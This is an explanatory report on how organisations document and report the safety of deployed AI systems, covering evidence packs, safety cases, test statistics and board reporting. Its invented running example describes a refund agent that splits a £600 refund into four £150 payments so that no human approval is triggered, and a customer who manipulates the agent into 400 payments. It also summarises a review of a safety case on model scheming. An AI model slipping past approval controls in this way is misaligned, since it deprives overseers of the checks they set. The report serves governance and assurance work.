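# Evidence Packs and Executive Reporting for the Safety of Deployed AI Systems

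## What evidence packs and executive reports are

Organisations use evidence packs and executive reports to document the safety of AI systems they have deployed. An evidence pack is a versioned collection of records that lets someone outside the team check specific safety claims about one AI system. An executive report is much shorter. It goes to senior management or the board of directors at set intervals, describes how safe the system currently is, and sets out the particular decisions they need to make. The organisation may be a developer, which builds a model, or a deployer, which puts a system based on that model to use. For example, a shop that runs its customer service on a bought-in model is a deployer.

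Both documents exist because the executives who could fund a repair to a deployed system, restrict it or shut it down rarely see it work, and what they know of it has passed through several people. The engineers and case workers who see it at work every day can often do little more than report a fault.

### From a log entry to a decision

In an invented example, a retailer lets an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as write text, answer complaints and pay refunds. A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, or a check that such a measure works. One of the retailer's controls sends every refund above £200 to a human for approval. One night the agent settles a £600 complaint with four payments of £150, so no human sees any of them.

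The only trace is four lines in the system's log, each recording an ordinary payment. If the log doesn't include a complaint number, nothing connects the lines and the fact never gets beyond the log. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes among an auditor's tasks checking whether logging captures the relevant interactions and whether monitoring produces alerts that staff can act on.

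Suppose an analyst does notice, and saves the four lines as a record. The record also needs details the log may not hold, such as the version of the model, its instructions and payment permissions that night, and the name of whoever approved that set-up. Lowenstein's *Methodology and Evidence Architecture*, guidance from a law firm, says the practical legal test is whether someone can trace a path from the original approval to what the system did at runtime. Without such links, a reader can't tell what the saved file means. IF4IT's *Establish the AI Governance Evidence Package*, a guide for practitioners, likewise criticises evidence that organisations store without relating it to anything.

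The safety claim comes next. It is a statement about the system that evidence could support or refute, with its conditions of use. The team rewrites the agent's instructions, runs 500 test complaints, finds two split refunds and claims a failure rate of 0.4 per cent. The division is correct, but *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), an audit of one AI pipeline, notes that a reader can verify a calculation even when nobody has reproduced the measurements behind it. Even if the counts are honest, two failures in 500 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4 per cent, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. An agent that handles 10,000 such complaints a month could therefore split roughly 140 refunds rather than 40. The claim also assumes that real customers write the way the test complaints do. *Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from the ICO, the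 UK's data protection regulator, describes assumptions as claims that people take as true without further backing, and they are easy to lose track of because nobody files a record for them.

The quarterly report may reduce all this to a green square beside the words "refund controls", leaving out the sample size and the two failures. A more useful summary would include an indicator, which is a number reported regularly to show whether a risk or a control is changing, and a threshold, which is a value fixed in advance at which the indicator triggers an action. If the retailer had agreed that the agent would lose its permission to pay refunds once split refunds exceeded 0.1 per cent, the report could hardly show 0.4 per cent as green.

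Information also gets lost between teams, as when the fraud team and the complaints desk each hold part of it and report separately. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association, warns boards about this in *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026). It cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, of whom 9 per cent said their organisation had a mature effort to coordinate such work. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher that sells audit software, ran the survey, so the figure is best read as a rough indication.

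Management can now pay for a better repair, stop the agent from handling refunds, or accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after controls. If a report doesn't include a request for a decision, it may be unclear afterwards whether anyone made one. The rule is therefore that a named person accepts or refuses the residual risk, and the reasons are kept on file.

The last link is the follow-up, which records who will do what by when and what the retest found. Follow-up can exist only on paper. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident-handling policies in 2017 but still left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them. Once the retailer moves to a newer model, even good records of the 500 tests become stale evidence, because they describe a system that nobody runs any more. Gomez and colleagues estimate that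 major releases by leading developers come roughly every 110 days, while organisations typically audit even their high-risk areas once a year. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) notes that several recent systems can already check evidence mechanically, and addresses the separate question of when an existing record may still count for a new version.

### Neighbouring documents

"Evidence pack" is a practitioners' term with no standard definition. Klarvo's *The document your auditor is going to ask for*, a software vendor's sales page, uses it for a 13-section export about one AI system. IF4IT's "evidence package" may instead concern a supplier, an incident or a single decision. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes a "minimum action-evidence bundle" that supports one consequential action by an agent, which the paper expressly does not propose as a new standard. *White Box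 Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) uses the phrase for information from inside a model, packaged so that an audit report can cite it. The ICO's "evidence index" is a list of documents for an AI audit, ranging from change logs to client contracts. Because the term has so many uses, it helps to specify the system, the version and the claims when asking a supplier for an evidence pack.

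Several better-established documents overlap with it.

| Document | What it holds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Events, in the order in which software wrote them | What the events mean, and for which claim |
| Model card | A developer's short description of a model: intended uses, test results, known limits | How the model behaves inside a deployer's product |
| System card | A fuller account of a model or system and its safeguards, usually from the time of release | What has changed since, and most of the underlying records |
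| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Whether the evidence is sound, if the reader cannot open it |
| Evidence pack | The records behind specific safety claims, with versions and dates | Whether the system is safe enough overall |
| Executive report | A short account of safety and the decisions it calls for | The detail, for which the reader needs the pack |

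The safety case is the type of document most similar to an evidence pack. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses the usual definition from safety engineering, which asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. A safety case therefore commits its author to a conclusion, whereas an evidence pack can still be good if it contains two failed tests and no argument that the system is safe.

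In practice, some of these documents contain others. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists logs and approval records among the evidence inside a safety case, if they are recent, authentic and traceable to a version of the system. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) includes model cards and system cards in its "Evidence Bundle". A model card in a pack is evidence of what the developer stated. Checking whether the statement holds for the retailer's refund agent requires the retailer's own records.

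### Who does what

Many organisations divide the work using the three lines model, which assigns responsibility for risk. The first line is the people who deliver a product and own its risks. At the retailer, this is the team that runs the agent and its £200 control. The second line is the risk function, made up of specialists in risk, compliance or security who advise, monitor and challenge that team. The third line is internal audit, a team inside the organisation that checks whether the controls work and is independent of the people who run them. An external auditor also assesses the organisation's controls or claims, often because a regulator or the board wants an outside view.

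Above them, senior management allocates money and can restrict the system, while the board decides how much risk the organisation will bear and oversees management. In its position paper on the model, the IIA also gives the board responsibility for hiring and firing the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, and for meeting that person privately without management. If the managers who draft the executive report would rather leave out the retailer's split refunds, the board could still learn about them in those meetings.

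The operating team would naturally produce most of the records in an evidence pack, and the risk function would assemble them and draft the executive report. Internal audit would then sample the pack and test some controls itself. But the risk function is part of management and, as the IIA's paper acknowledges, never fully independent of it. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, relays a criticism from research on the three lines model that the risk function might not realise it sees only what the operating team chooses to show it. Direct access to the log would help with this more than a tidier pack. Internal audit could give directors a more accurate picture of risk, as Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, but senior management can capture the audit function. External auditors look more independent but may see less,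 because developers have security reasons to withhold their most sensitive material.

The boundaries between the lines are also less firm than the numbering suggests. On 8 July 2026 the IIA replaced its paper with a new statement aimed primarily at boards, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds the core structure unchanged. The risk-management commentator Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, objects that the new description of the second line fits information security, finance and quality assurance about as well as it fits risk managers, and asks which board decision the model would change. His objection has some force for readers of evidence packs, because "reviewed by the second line" means little until they know who the reviewer reports to and whether the reviewer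 helped build the control.

In a survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals cited by Schuett (2022), 75 per cent said their organisation followed the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. AI companies had not visibly adopted it at that time, although the large technology firms did have internal auditors. In September 2026, six companies pledged a similar four-layer arrangement in a White House accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

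### What hashes and signatures can show

Readers of a record need some assurance that nobody has changed it since the team made it. Three techniques provide this. A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different string, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A digital signature combines the hash with a secret key that only the signer holds, so anyone with the matching public key can confirm which key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. Often each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on.

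*AI Deployment Authorisation* combines hashes with an append-only collection. Every item in its evidence bundle has a hash and a timestamp, and the whole bundle also has a hash, which fixes what the evidence was when someone authorised the system. If somebody outside the team keeps a copy of the bundle's hash, nobody can add or remove a warning after an accident without detection. Without that copy, whoever controls both the files and the hashes can replace both.

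None of this shows whether the record was accurate to begin with. If the retailer's tester ran 50 complaints but typed 500, the hash can show only that the figure has not changed since. A hash also cannot reveal a failed test that the team left out of the pack. To find such errors and omissions, someone has to repeat the test or compare the pack with a source the team does not control, such as the bank's list of payments.

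### Where the practice comes from

Evidence packs have precedents in at least three fields. Financial auditors keep working papers, and in the United States the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, a standard from the body that oversees auditors of listed companies, requires enough detail for an experienced auditor who had no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did and found. Auditors must keep information that contradicts their conclusions. They have 14 days after releasing their report to assemble the file. After that they may delete nothing, and every addition needs a date, a name and a reason. Hazardous industries use safety cases, which according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) have been used for six decades in sectors such as nuclear power, defence and car-making. Banks have long had to manage the risk that a statistical model misleads them. US regulators issued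 joint guidance on this in 2011 and replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes an inventory of models and "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed. It covers conventional statistical models and simpler forms of AI. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which would include the retailer's refund agent, as "novel and rapidly evolving", and the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of them.

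## What an evidence pack should contain: the design proposals

Anyone assembling an evidence pack must choose its contents from published proposals, which differ mainly in what each record covers. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes collecting evidence about a deployment, meaning one system in one use and one jurisdiction. *Beyond Task Success* proposes collecting it about a single action by an agent, and a safety case organises it around an argument. A good contents list draws on all three. For AI, these are still proposals, and none includes a measurement of whether keeping such records reduces harm.

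### A bundle for each deployment

In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, the engineer Daniel Saparning proposes that AI systems should need a certificate before high-risk use, as aircraft do before they fly. The paper describes a deployment by its model, its data, the actions it can take, the role of humans, the means of stopping it and its intended use. For the retailer's refund agent, paying out money is an action and the £200 approval rule is part of the human role, so a pack that described only the model would omit both.

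The evidence bundle includes security attestations, monitoring plans, records of where data came from, and findings from red teams, who attack a system to expose its faults. Each policy lists the types of evidence it requires and the minimum quantity of each. Software checks for these before scoring starts. If anything is missing, the software rejects the system or refers the matter to a human.

The system then receives scores from 0 to 100, with confidence intervals, for risk (R), alignment with human goals and rules (A), effects on third parties (E), control (C) and auditability (T). It passes only if min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold for that use and jurisdiction, so high accuracy can't make up for a missing off switch. Where human safety is at stake, the lower end of each confidence interval must also clear the threshold, so a small test makes it harder to pass. An audit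 package contains the policy version, the list of evidence, the test results, the scores and the decision. The resulting certificate has an expiry date, and the issuer can revoke it after a serious incident or a change beyond the approved scope.

The most useful part of the design is that it keeps the decision in the same file as the evidence. The scoring is less convincing, because the paper defines R as the expected probability and severity of harm, yet the formula rejects a system whose R is too low. A high score must therefore mean little risk, but the definitions don't state this. Saparning also expects hashes to expose fake audits, but a hash computed from a forged report will match that report.

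### A bundle for each action

*Beyond Task Success* addresses the narrower problem of how to establish whether an agent was allowed to make a change it has already made in the outside world. The paper's minimum action-evidence bundle has seven fields. The right-hand column below shows what they would contain for the second of the four £150 payments in the invented refund example.

| Field | What it records | The second £150 payment |
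|---|---|---|
| Delegated identity and authority scope | On whose authority the agent acted, and how far that authority went | Refund service account, up to £200 without approval |
| Policy identifier and decision record | Which version of which rule applied, and the verdict | Refund rule, version 3: allow |
| Pre-action state reference | The facts on which the system decided | £150 already paid on this complaint |
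| Proposed action and resolved parameters | Exactly what the agent was about to do | Pay £150 to the customer's card |
| Mediation outcome and exception path | Whether a control blocked or changed the action, or a human approved it | No approval requested |
| External side-effect handle | The reference number in the outside system | The bank's payment number |
| Trace linkage and optional attestation | A link to the full log and, where necessary, proof that a safeguard ran | Log reference |

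The third row would have exposed the split refund because it shows the earlier payment beside the new one. But every field could be complete and correct even if the rule was bad. Version 3 checks each payment separately, so all four complied with it.

The paper illustrates the bundle with an imaginary purchasing agent. In one version, the agent consults an out-of-date supplier list and sends a valid-looking order to an unapproved firm. In another, which the paper calls "evidence-poor", the agent stops for approval, but the record omits who gave it and the state of the budget at the time, so the company can't prove the purchase was proper even if it was. In a third, a crude rule blocks a legitimate emergency order. The paper predicts that companies with complete bundles will settle disputes more cheaply than companies that log only final outputs, but leaves testing this to later work.

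### A structured argument

A safety case, unlike either bundle, includes reasoning about why the records should reassure anyone. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, as is commonly done. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test result, and the argument explains why those facts make the claim believable.

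Suppose the retailer claims that its refund agent causes no significant loss. It could divide this into two smaller claims, that the agent rarely attempts an unauthorised refund and that the payment system blocks the attempts it does make. The argument is that money can leave only if the agent tries and the block fails. Writing this out makes a weak point obvious, since a block that checks each payment separately will miss a refund split into several payments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises a published template for AI safety cases in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between, so a reader can dispute the data but has no stated reasoning to examine.

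Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could undo a claim. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) cites several reports of engineers using defeaters on real systems to counter confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case for a coding agent at a company it calls RobotCorp, with the defeaters written beside the claims. The case supports a decision about whether to pay for more work. It explicitly does not argue that the agent is safe to deploy, and it sets out which controls and evidence a deployment would still need.

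Long arguments can also be weaker than readers expect. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of a case with seven parts, all of which must hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the whole, a reader would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part, because 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. With 95 per cent confidence in each part, confidence in the whole would be only about 70 per cent. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent, and a case with several separate arguments for the same claim could justify more confidence. Even so, the result is a good reason to keep the number of claims in a pack small.

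### The contents list

The following list combines the three designs. Each item answers a question that a reader from outside the team would otherwise have to ask the team.

| Item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Exact system version and configuration | Which model, instructions, tools and permissions do these records describe? |
| Intended use and limits | What is the system for, and where should nobody rely on it? |
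| Hazards and safety claims | What could cause harm, and what does the organisation say about each possibility? |
| Tests, with design, sample size and uncertainty | How did the system perform, and how far could the true rate differ from the result? |
| Safeguards, with proof of testing | Does each control work when something goes wrong? |
| Runtime logs | What did the system do in real use, and how much of it did the log capture? |
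| Incidents and near misses | What has gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong? |
| Changes since the last pack | Which of the older results still apply? |
| Human approvals and exceptions | Who allowed what, under which rule, and when did someone set the rule aside? |
| Accepted residual risk | Which risks remain, who accepted them, and until when? |
| Known gaps | What has nobody tested, recorded or understood? |

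Recording the version is difficult when the model belongs to a supplier. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* warns that suppliers may update a model outside the control of the company that uses it, sometimes without notice. A deployer can record the supplier's version identifier and rerun a small fixed set of tests every week to catch changes that the identifier doesn't reflect.

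*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao, 2026) gives a test for the safety claims in a pack. A claim is auditable if the organisation specifies, before anyone reaches a verdict, the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and a rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so it is not auditable. In Zhao's constructed example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its document agent sends. For one email, the only trace of approval is a confirmation in the agent's own chat window, while the separate server that issues permissions has no approval on file. If that server's log is complete, this email contradicts the firm's claim. For another email, the firm lost the server's log during a storage migration. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", because the approval may have existed,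 and the lost log is recorded as a separate finding. A pack that allowed only "pass" or "fail" would misreport this email.

The pack should also state the limits of several items, since records often prove less than their titles suggest. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) notes that a recorded approval does not show that the approver understood the consequences, and that a signed acceptance of risk does not show that anyone assessed the risk correctly. It adds that a record that a team installed a safeguard does not show that the safeguard works, which is why the list requires proof of testing. For the retailer, a tester would split a refund and confirm that the payment system stops it.

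A pack can't hold every line of a large log, but it can give the share of events that the log captured. Brömme expresses this as C = M / N, where N is the number of events that should have left a record and M is the number for which someone found and validated one. If the bank lists 40,000 refunds in a quarter and the agent's log has matching entries for 39,200, then C is 0.98 and 800 refunds need explaining. N has to come from outside the log. If the retailer counted only the refunds in the agent's log, N would leave out the missing 800 and C would be 1. Zhao proves that when all the records come from the team under examination and could omit a violation, no sound rule can confirm that every action followed the policy, though one authenticated violation can be enough to refute that claim.

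Known gaps are the easiest item for a template to leave out. *Spec*, a practitioner's template for US financial firms that use Microsoft's AI agents, has ten folders: summary, identity, approvals, audit logs, decision logs, testing, monitoring, incidents, risk assessments and regulatory mappings. Its rules are sensible. For example, every claim in the summary must have support in another folder, and the version in the inventory must match the version in the logs. But it has no folder for known gaps or accepted residual risk. The sample summary reports 1,247 interactions and a "GREEN" posture with all controls operational, but does not give the number of tests behind that assessment.

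### Three thousand tests without a failure

A good test result can still leave a gap in the evidence. In an invented continuation of the refund agent example, the retailer has repaired the agent and wants it to handle 500,000 conversations a quarter. Testers run 3,000 conversations and find no unauthorised refunds. Reporting a failure rate of zero in the pack would claim more than this result supports.

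Let p be the true share of conversations that end in an unauthorised refund. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. With 3,000 tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. At 500,000 conversations a quarter, that allows up to about 500 unauthorised refunds. (The bound is one-sided. A two-sided interval, like the one behind the earlier figure of 1.4 per cent, would put the upper end at about 0.12 per cent.) Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons for complications that nobody has yet seen (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995).

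The true figure may well be far below 500. But if it were 100 a quarter, a rate of 0.02 per cent, there would still be about a 55 per cent chance that all 3,000 tests came out clean. The testers would need 30,000 clean conversations to lower the bound to 50 refunds a quarter.

This assumes that the tests resemble real use and that each one adds new information. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) cautions that a language model's outputs are not always independent. If the testers wrote 60 complaints and reworded each one 50 times, and the agent treats every version of a complaint the same way, the tests provide only 60 independent results. The bound is then 3/60, or 5 per cent.

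The answer also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries in the same way, and repeats the calculation under strict, medium and broad definitions of failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked when a report lists zero events. If the retailer's testers looked only for single payments above £200, they would count all four £150 payments as successes.

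In the pack, the result might look like this. All details are invented.

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | In text conversations with UK customers, refund agent 4.2 makes an unauthorised refund in fewer than 0.1 per cent of conversations. |
| Definition | A refund is unauthorised if it takes the total paid on one complaint above £200 and the payment system holds no earlier human approval. |
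| Evidence | 3,000 different test conversations, one run, no unauthorised refunds. 95 per cent upper bound: 0.1 per cent, or about 500 a quarter. |
| Source of the count | The test payment ledger, which the agent cannot edit. |
| Stated gap | Testers based the conversations on last year's complaints. None involved a customer trying to trick the agent, and none ran beyond 20 messages. The bound does not cover such cases. |
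| Next check | After each month, internal audit compares every refund with the approvals on file. A rate of 0.1 per cent or more contradicts the claim. |
| Decision needed | The head of customer service accepts or refuses a possible loss of £150,000 a quarter (500 refunds at £300 each). |

Software could store much of this in the six machine-readable fields that Xiaofei Zhao proposes in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, but the last two rows need a person. The retailer will soon learn more from the monthly check than it did from the tests, because the check covers every real refund. The tests matter most before launch and after each change, when there is no record of real use.

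### Retention, privacy and access

The refund agent's conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes card details or an account of an illness. Any record the retailer keeps could help someone reconstruct a failure, but it could also leak. Brömme argues that organisations should settle this trade-off in a written policy rather than leave it to software defaults. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents in organisations, recommends collecting evidence in proportion to its purpose, with set retention periods and justified sampling. It requires organisations to keep the agent's own account of an action separate from the authoritative record of what happened, which for a refund is the bank's record. It does not require them to keep a model's hidden reasoning.

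*Spec* gives seven years as the typical retention period for regulated financial firms. A retailer may face different legal minimums and may also have to delete personal data, which it cannot do if its storage permits no deletion. It could keep the transcripts in a separate store with a deletion date, and put only complaint numbers, amounts, approvals and verdicts in the permanent pack. Once the transcripts are deleted, nobody can check whether the testers judged them correctly, so the pack should give the deletion date and an independent reviewer should sample the transcripts before then.

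Redaction raises a similar difficulty, because the person who blacks out a customer's name could also black out an embarrassing sentence. *Spec* requires human review of redactions even when software assembles the pack. It would help if the reviewer came from outside the operating team and the pack listed the reason for each redaction.

*Spec* limits access to compliance, audit and legal staff, gives external auditors access for a fixed time, and logs who opened which pack. That is too narrow for the retailer, whose engineers need to see failures to fix them. Internal audit needs the full records without having to ask the operating team for them. Directors don't need transcripts, but they should see the claims, results and gaps. Some material will remain confidential even from outside reviewers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield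 and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a developer at least disclose that such evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted reviewers examine it under controlled conditions.

### Whether packs reward volume and good news

The main objection to evidence packs is that they encourage people to collect many favourable documents. The people who assemble a pack usually want the system to stay in use. Saparning's sufficiency check counts types and quantities of evidence, and *Spec*'s checklist requires all ten sections to be filled. A team could satisfy both with hundreds of pages that have little to do with the most likely accident. Safety engineers know this problem from safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* uses the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision, as investigators said the one for Britain's Nimrod aircraft did.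 The paper also reports a criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases make people reason worse and would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. A pack without an argument is closer to what Greenblatt wants, but it also makes irrelevant material harder to spot.

One reply is to write the claims first. If the retailer settles its claims and decision rules before collecting evidence, a document that bears on none of them adds nothing. This deals fairly well with volume but less well with selection, because the team can choose claims it expects to pass. Zhao's rewritten email claim is narrower than the firm's original statement and leaves out emails without attachments. The retailer could likewise claim that no single refund above £200 goes out without approval, which was true even on the night of the four £150 payments. Someone outside the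 team has to compare the claims with the list of hazards and ask about any hazard that has no claim.

Another reply is to make counter-evidence compulsory, as US audit rules do for financial auditors' working papers. For tests, this means listing every run. Suppose the refund agent's true failure rate is exactly 0.1 per cent. A single set of 3,000 tests then has a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures, but a team that runs the whole set five times has a 23 per cent chance of at least one run without failures. If the team files only that run, the 95 per cent bound in the pack is invalid. For arguments, *Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes a documented search for defeaters an essential part of the case. Authors can game this by raising weak objections that they can easily answer, which *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls "confidence-inflating" defeaters. It proposes a form that records each defeater's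 rationale, assumptions and possible impact. This record matters most when the authors dismiss a defeater, because a reviewer who checks it can more easily find a poor dismissal.

The remaining reply is therefore to name a reviewer whose job is to find faults. There is some evidence that such reviewers do find them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They found that the safety case did not define severe harm or make clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The safety case also assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers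 gave real counterexamples, including a faulty software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. They judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use.

These are substantial criticisms of a document that the reviewers considered unusually explicit. But the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not establish whether the case had played any part in the decision to release the model or was only a research exercise. They also reviewed only one case and don't report that DeepMind changed anything as a result. The study is good evidence that reviewers who look for faults find some that authors miss, but it doesn't show whether such reviews make anyone safer.

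Time is also a difficulty, because the review took about four person-months, spread over three months. If major releases come roughly every 110 days, as Gomez and colleagues estimate, a review that began on release day would finish about three weeks before the next model arrived. Reviewers would need to start while the developer was still building the system, but *Assurance 2.0* observes that outside reviewers typically take part only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. For a retailer with one refund agent, a single reviewer with direct access to the bank's payment list could check the main claim in a few days.

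## How a regular report to senior management leads to decisions

An executive report is useful if it tells someone about a problem while they can still fix it. Much of the detailed guidance on such reports comes from banking and from the chemical and offshore oil industries, where managers have long supervised hazards they can't watch directly. Advice to boards about AI is less detailed. *AI Safety*, a law firm's briefing for directors by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, recommends regular reviews and asking whether anyone tested a tool before deployment. It doesn't specify what a report should contain, how often it should arrive or which results should prompt action.

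### What the report contains

Suppose the retailer has expanded its repaired refund agent from 200,000 conversations a quarter to 500,000. One night in September, a customer gets the agent to make 400 payments of £150 on a single complaint. The fraud team notices in the morning and switches off the agent's refunds. The table shows how an invented report for that quarter might cover the agent, and which record in the evidence pack supports each entry.

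| Part of the report | Entry for the refund agent | Record in the pack |
|---|---|---|
| System and risk level | Refund agent 4.2. High risk, because it can pay up to £200 without a human | Inventory entry |
| Changes since the last report | Conversations up from 200,000 to 500,000. Same model and instructions | Traffic count, version history |
| Indicators | 9 incidents, or 1.8 per 100,000 conversations (95 per cent interval 0.8 to 3.4). Last quarter: 4, or 2.0 (0.5 to 5.1) | Incident list and definition |
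| Incidents and near misses | One severe incident, costing £60,000. Eight minor ones, costing £2,400 in all. 60 near misses | Incident files, bank's payment list |
| Overdue fixes | The payment system still checks each payment separately. The repair was due on 31 July | Repair ticket |
| Failed or untested controls | No test has included a customer who tries to trick the agent | List of known gaps |
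| Confidence in the evidence | High for payments, which the bank records. Low for wrong advice, which staff count only if a customer complains | Audit note on coverage |
| Decision requested | Keep refunds off until the repair passes its tests, and pay £40,000 for it. Owner: chief operating officer. Decide by 7 November | Decision log |

An executive who doubts the report's figure of nine incidents can ask for the list. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2019), a set of principles for the most important banks, calls for this kind of link between a report and its underlying data. Banks should reconcile the two, keep an inventory of the checks they run on the figures, and explain any errors. At the retailer, internal audit could pick three figures from each report and recalculate them from the evidence pack. If it counted 11 incidents instead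 of nine, management would have to account for the other two.

Overdue fixes need their own row because they can reveal a weakness before it causes harm. *Performance Indicators in major hazard industries* (Whewell, 2012), which gives a British offshore regulator's view, recommends that senior managers watch the backlog of safety-critical maintenance and the numbers of temporary repairs and overridden safety systems. Britain's offshore industry agreed to compare companies on two such measures, overdue safety-critical maintenance and unresolved findings from independent inspectors. The retailer's equivalent is the payment repair, which was more than a month overdue when the customer exploited the unrepaired weakness.

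The row on confidence stops readers from treating all figures as equally reliable. Few customers who receive wrong advice will realise it, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that the advice is good. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance* (2026) similarly recommends that risk reports state the limitations of their estimates and any important assumptions.

A request for a decision works best if it includes what will happen if nobody answers. Here, refunds stay off, so a delay doesn't put customers' money at risk, though it inconveniences the managers who want the agent back. The next report should give the status of the repair. The Basel reporting principles include the progress of agreed measures among a report's contents, which makes it harder to lose track of a promised fix between meetings.

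A company with 40 AI systems can't give each one eight rows. It could give low-risk systems one line each in an inventory and reserve the full entry for high-risk systems and any that have crossed a threshold. To decide what to cut, it can apply the Basel principles' test that a report may omit information only if it would not have changed a decision. No one should apply the test to information about their own work.

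### Management's report and the board's

Senior management needs a frequent report with details such as each late repair and each failed test. The board, which oversees management, needs less detail but has to hear about management's own failures. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's governance guidelines, management should tell a bank's board not only about strategy and finances but also about breaches of risk limits, failures of internal controls, legal concerns and matters that whistleblowers have raised.

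For the refund agent, the chief operating officer can approve £40,000 and keep refunds switched off. The board's report would cover the incident, the late repair and the officer's decision in a paragraph, and include a broader question that management shouldn't settle alone, such as whether the retailer wants any AI agent to pay out money without human involvement. Both reports should use the same records, so that a director and an executive who compare them find the same nine incidents.

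The Basel reporting principles conclude that a board's report needs more written explanation than management's because it combines more information. They also make the board responsible for deciding what it needs and for telling management when the reports fall short. EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* (2026), a guide from a US non-profit organisation, suggests a standard "AI Performance Report" with consistent measures, which few boards yet have. One of its questions for directors is whether management withholds important reports from them. Directors can't answer this from the reports management sends them.

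### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator counts the times a control failed to achieve its purpose, such as refunds that went out without approval. A leading indicator comes from a routine check on whether the control is working as intended, such as the share of split refunds that the payment system blocks in a weekly test. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical plants from Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends both for every critical control. Its worked example limits each control to one lagging indicator and at most two leading ones. The guide recommends both because failures discovered after a major accident often surprise senior managers who believed the controls worked.

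Comparing the leading and lagging indicators can also help diagnose problems. If the leading indicators are on target but harm still occurs, the control is probably the wrong one, like the £200 rule that all four £150 payments satisfied. If the leading indicators are poor but the lagging one is good, HSE infers that the leading indicators are probably too remote from the control that matters, as when a company counts completed induction courses instead of testing whether workers can do a dangerous job.

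That inference is less reliable when the harm is rare. HSE's guide notes that chance often determines whether a failure has minor or catastrophic results. If the weekly tests showed that one split refund in ten got through, but no customer had yet exploited this, the most likely explanation would be luck. The retailer should repair the control before it considers changing the indicator.

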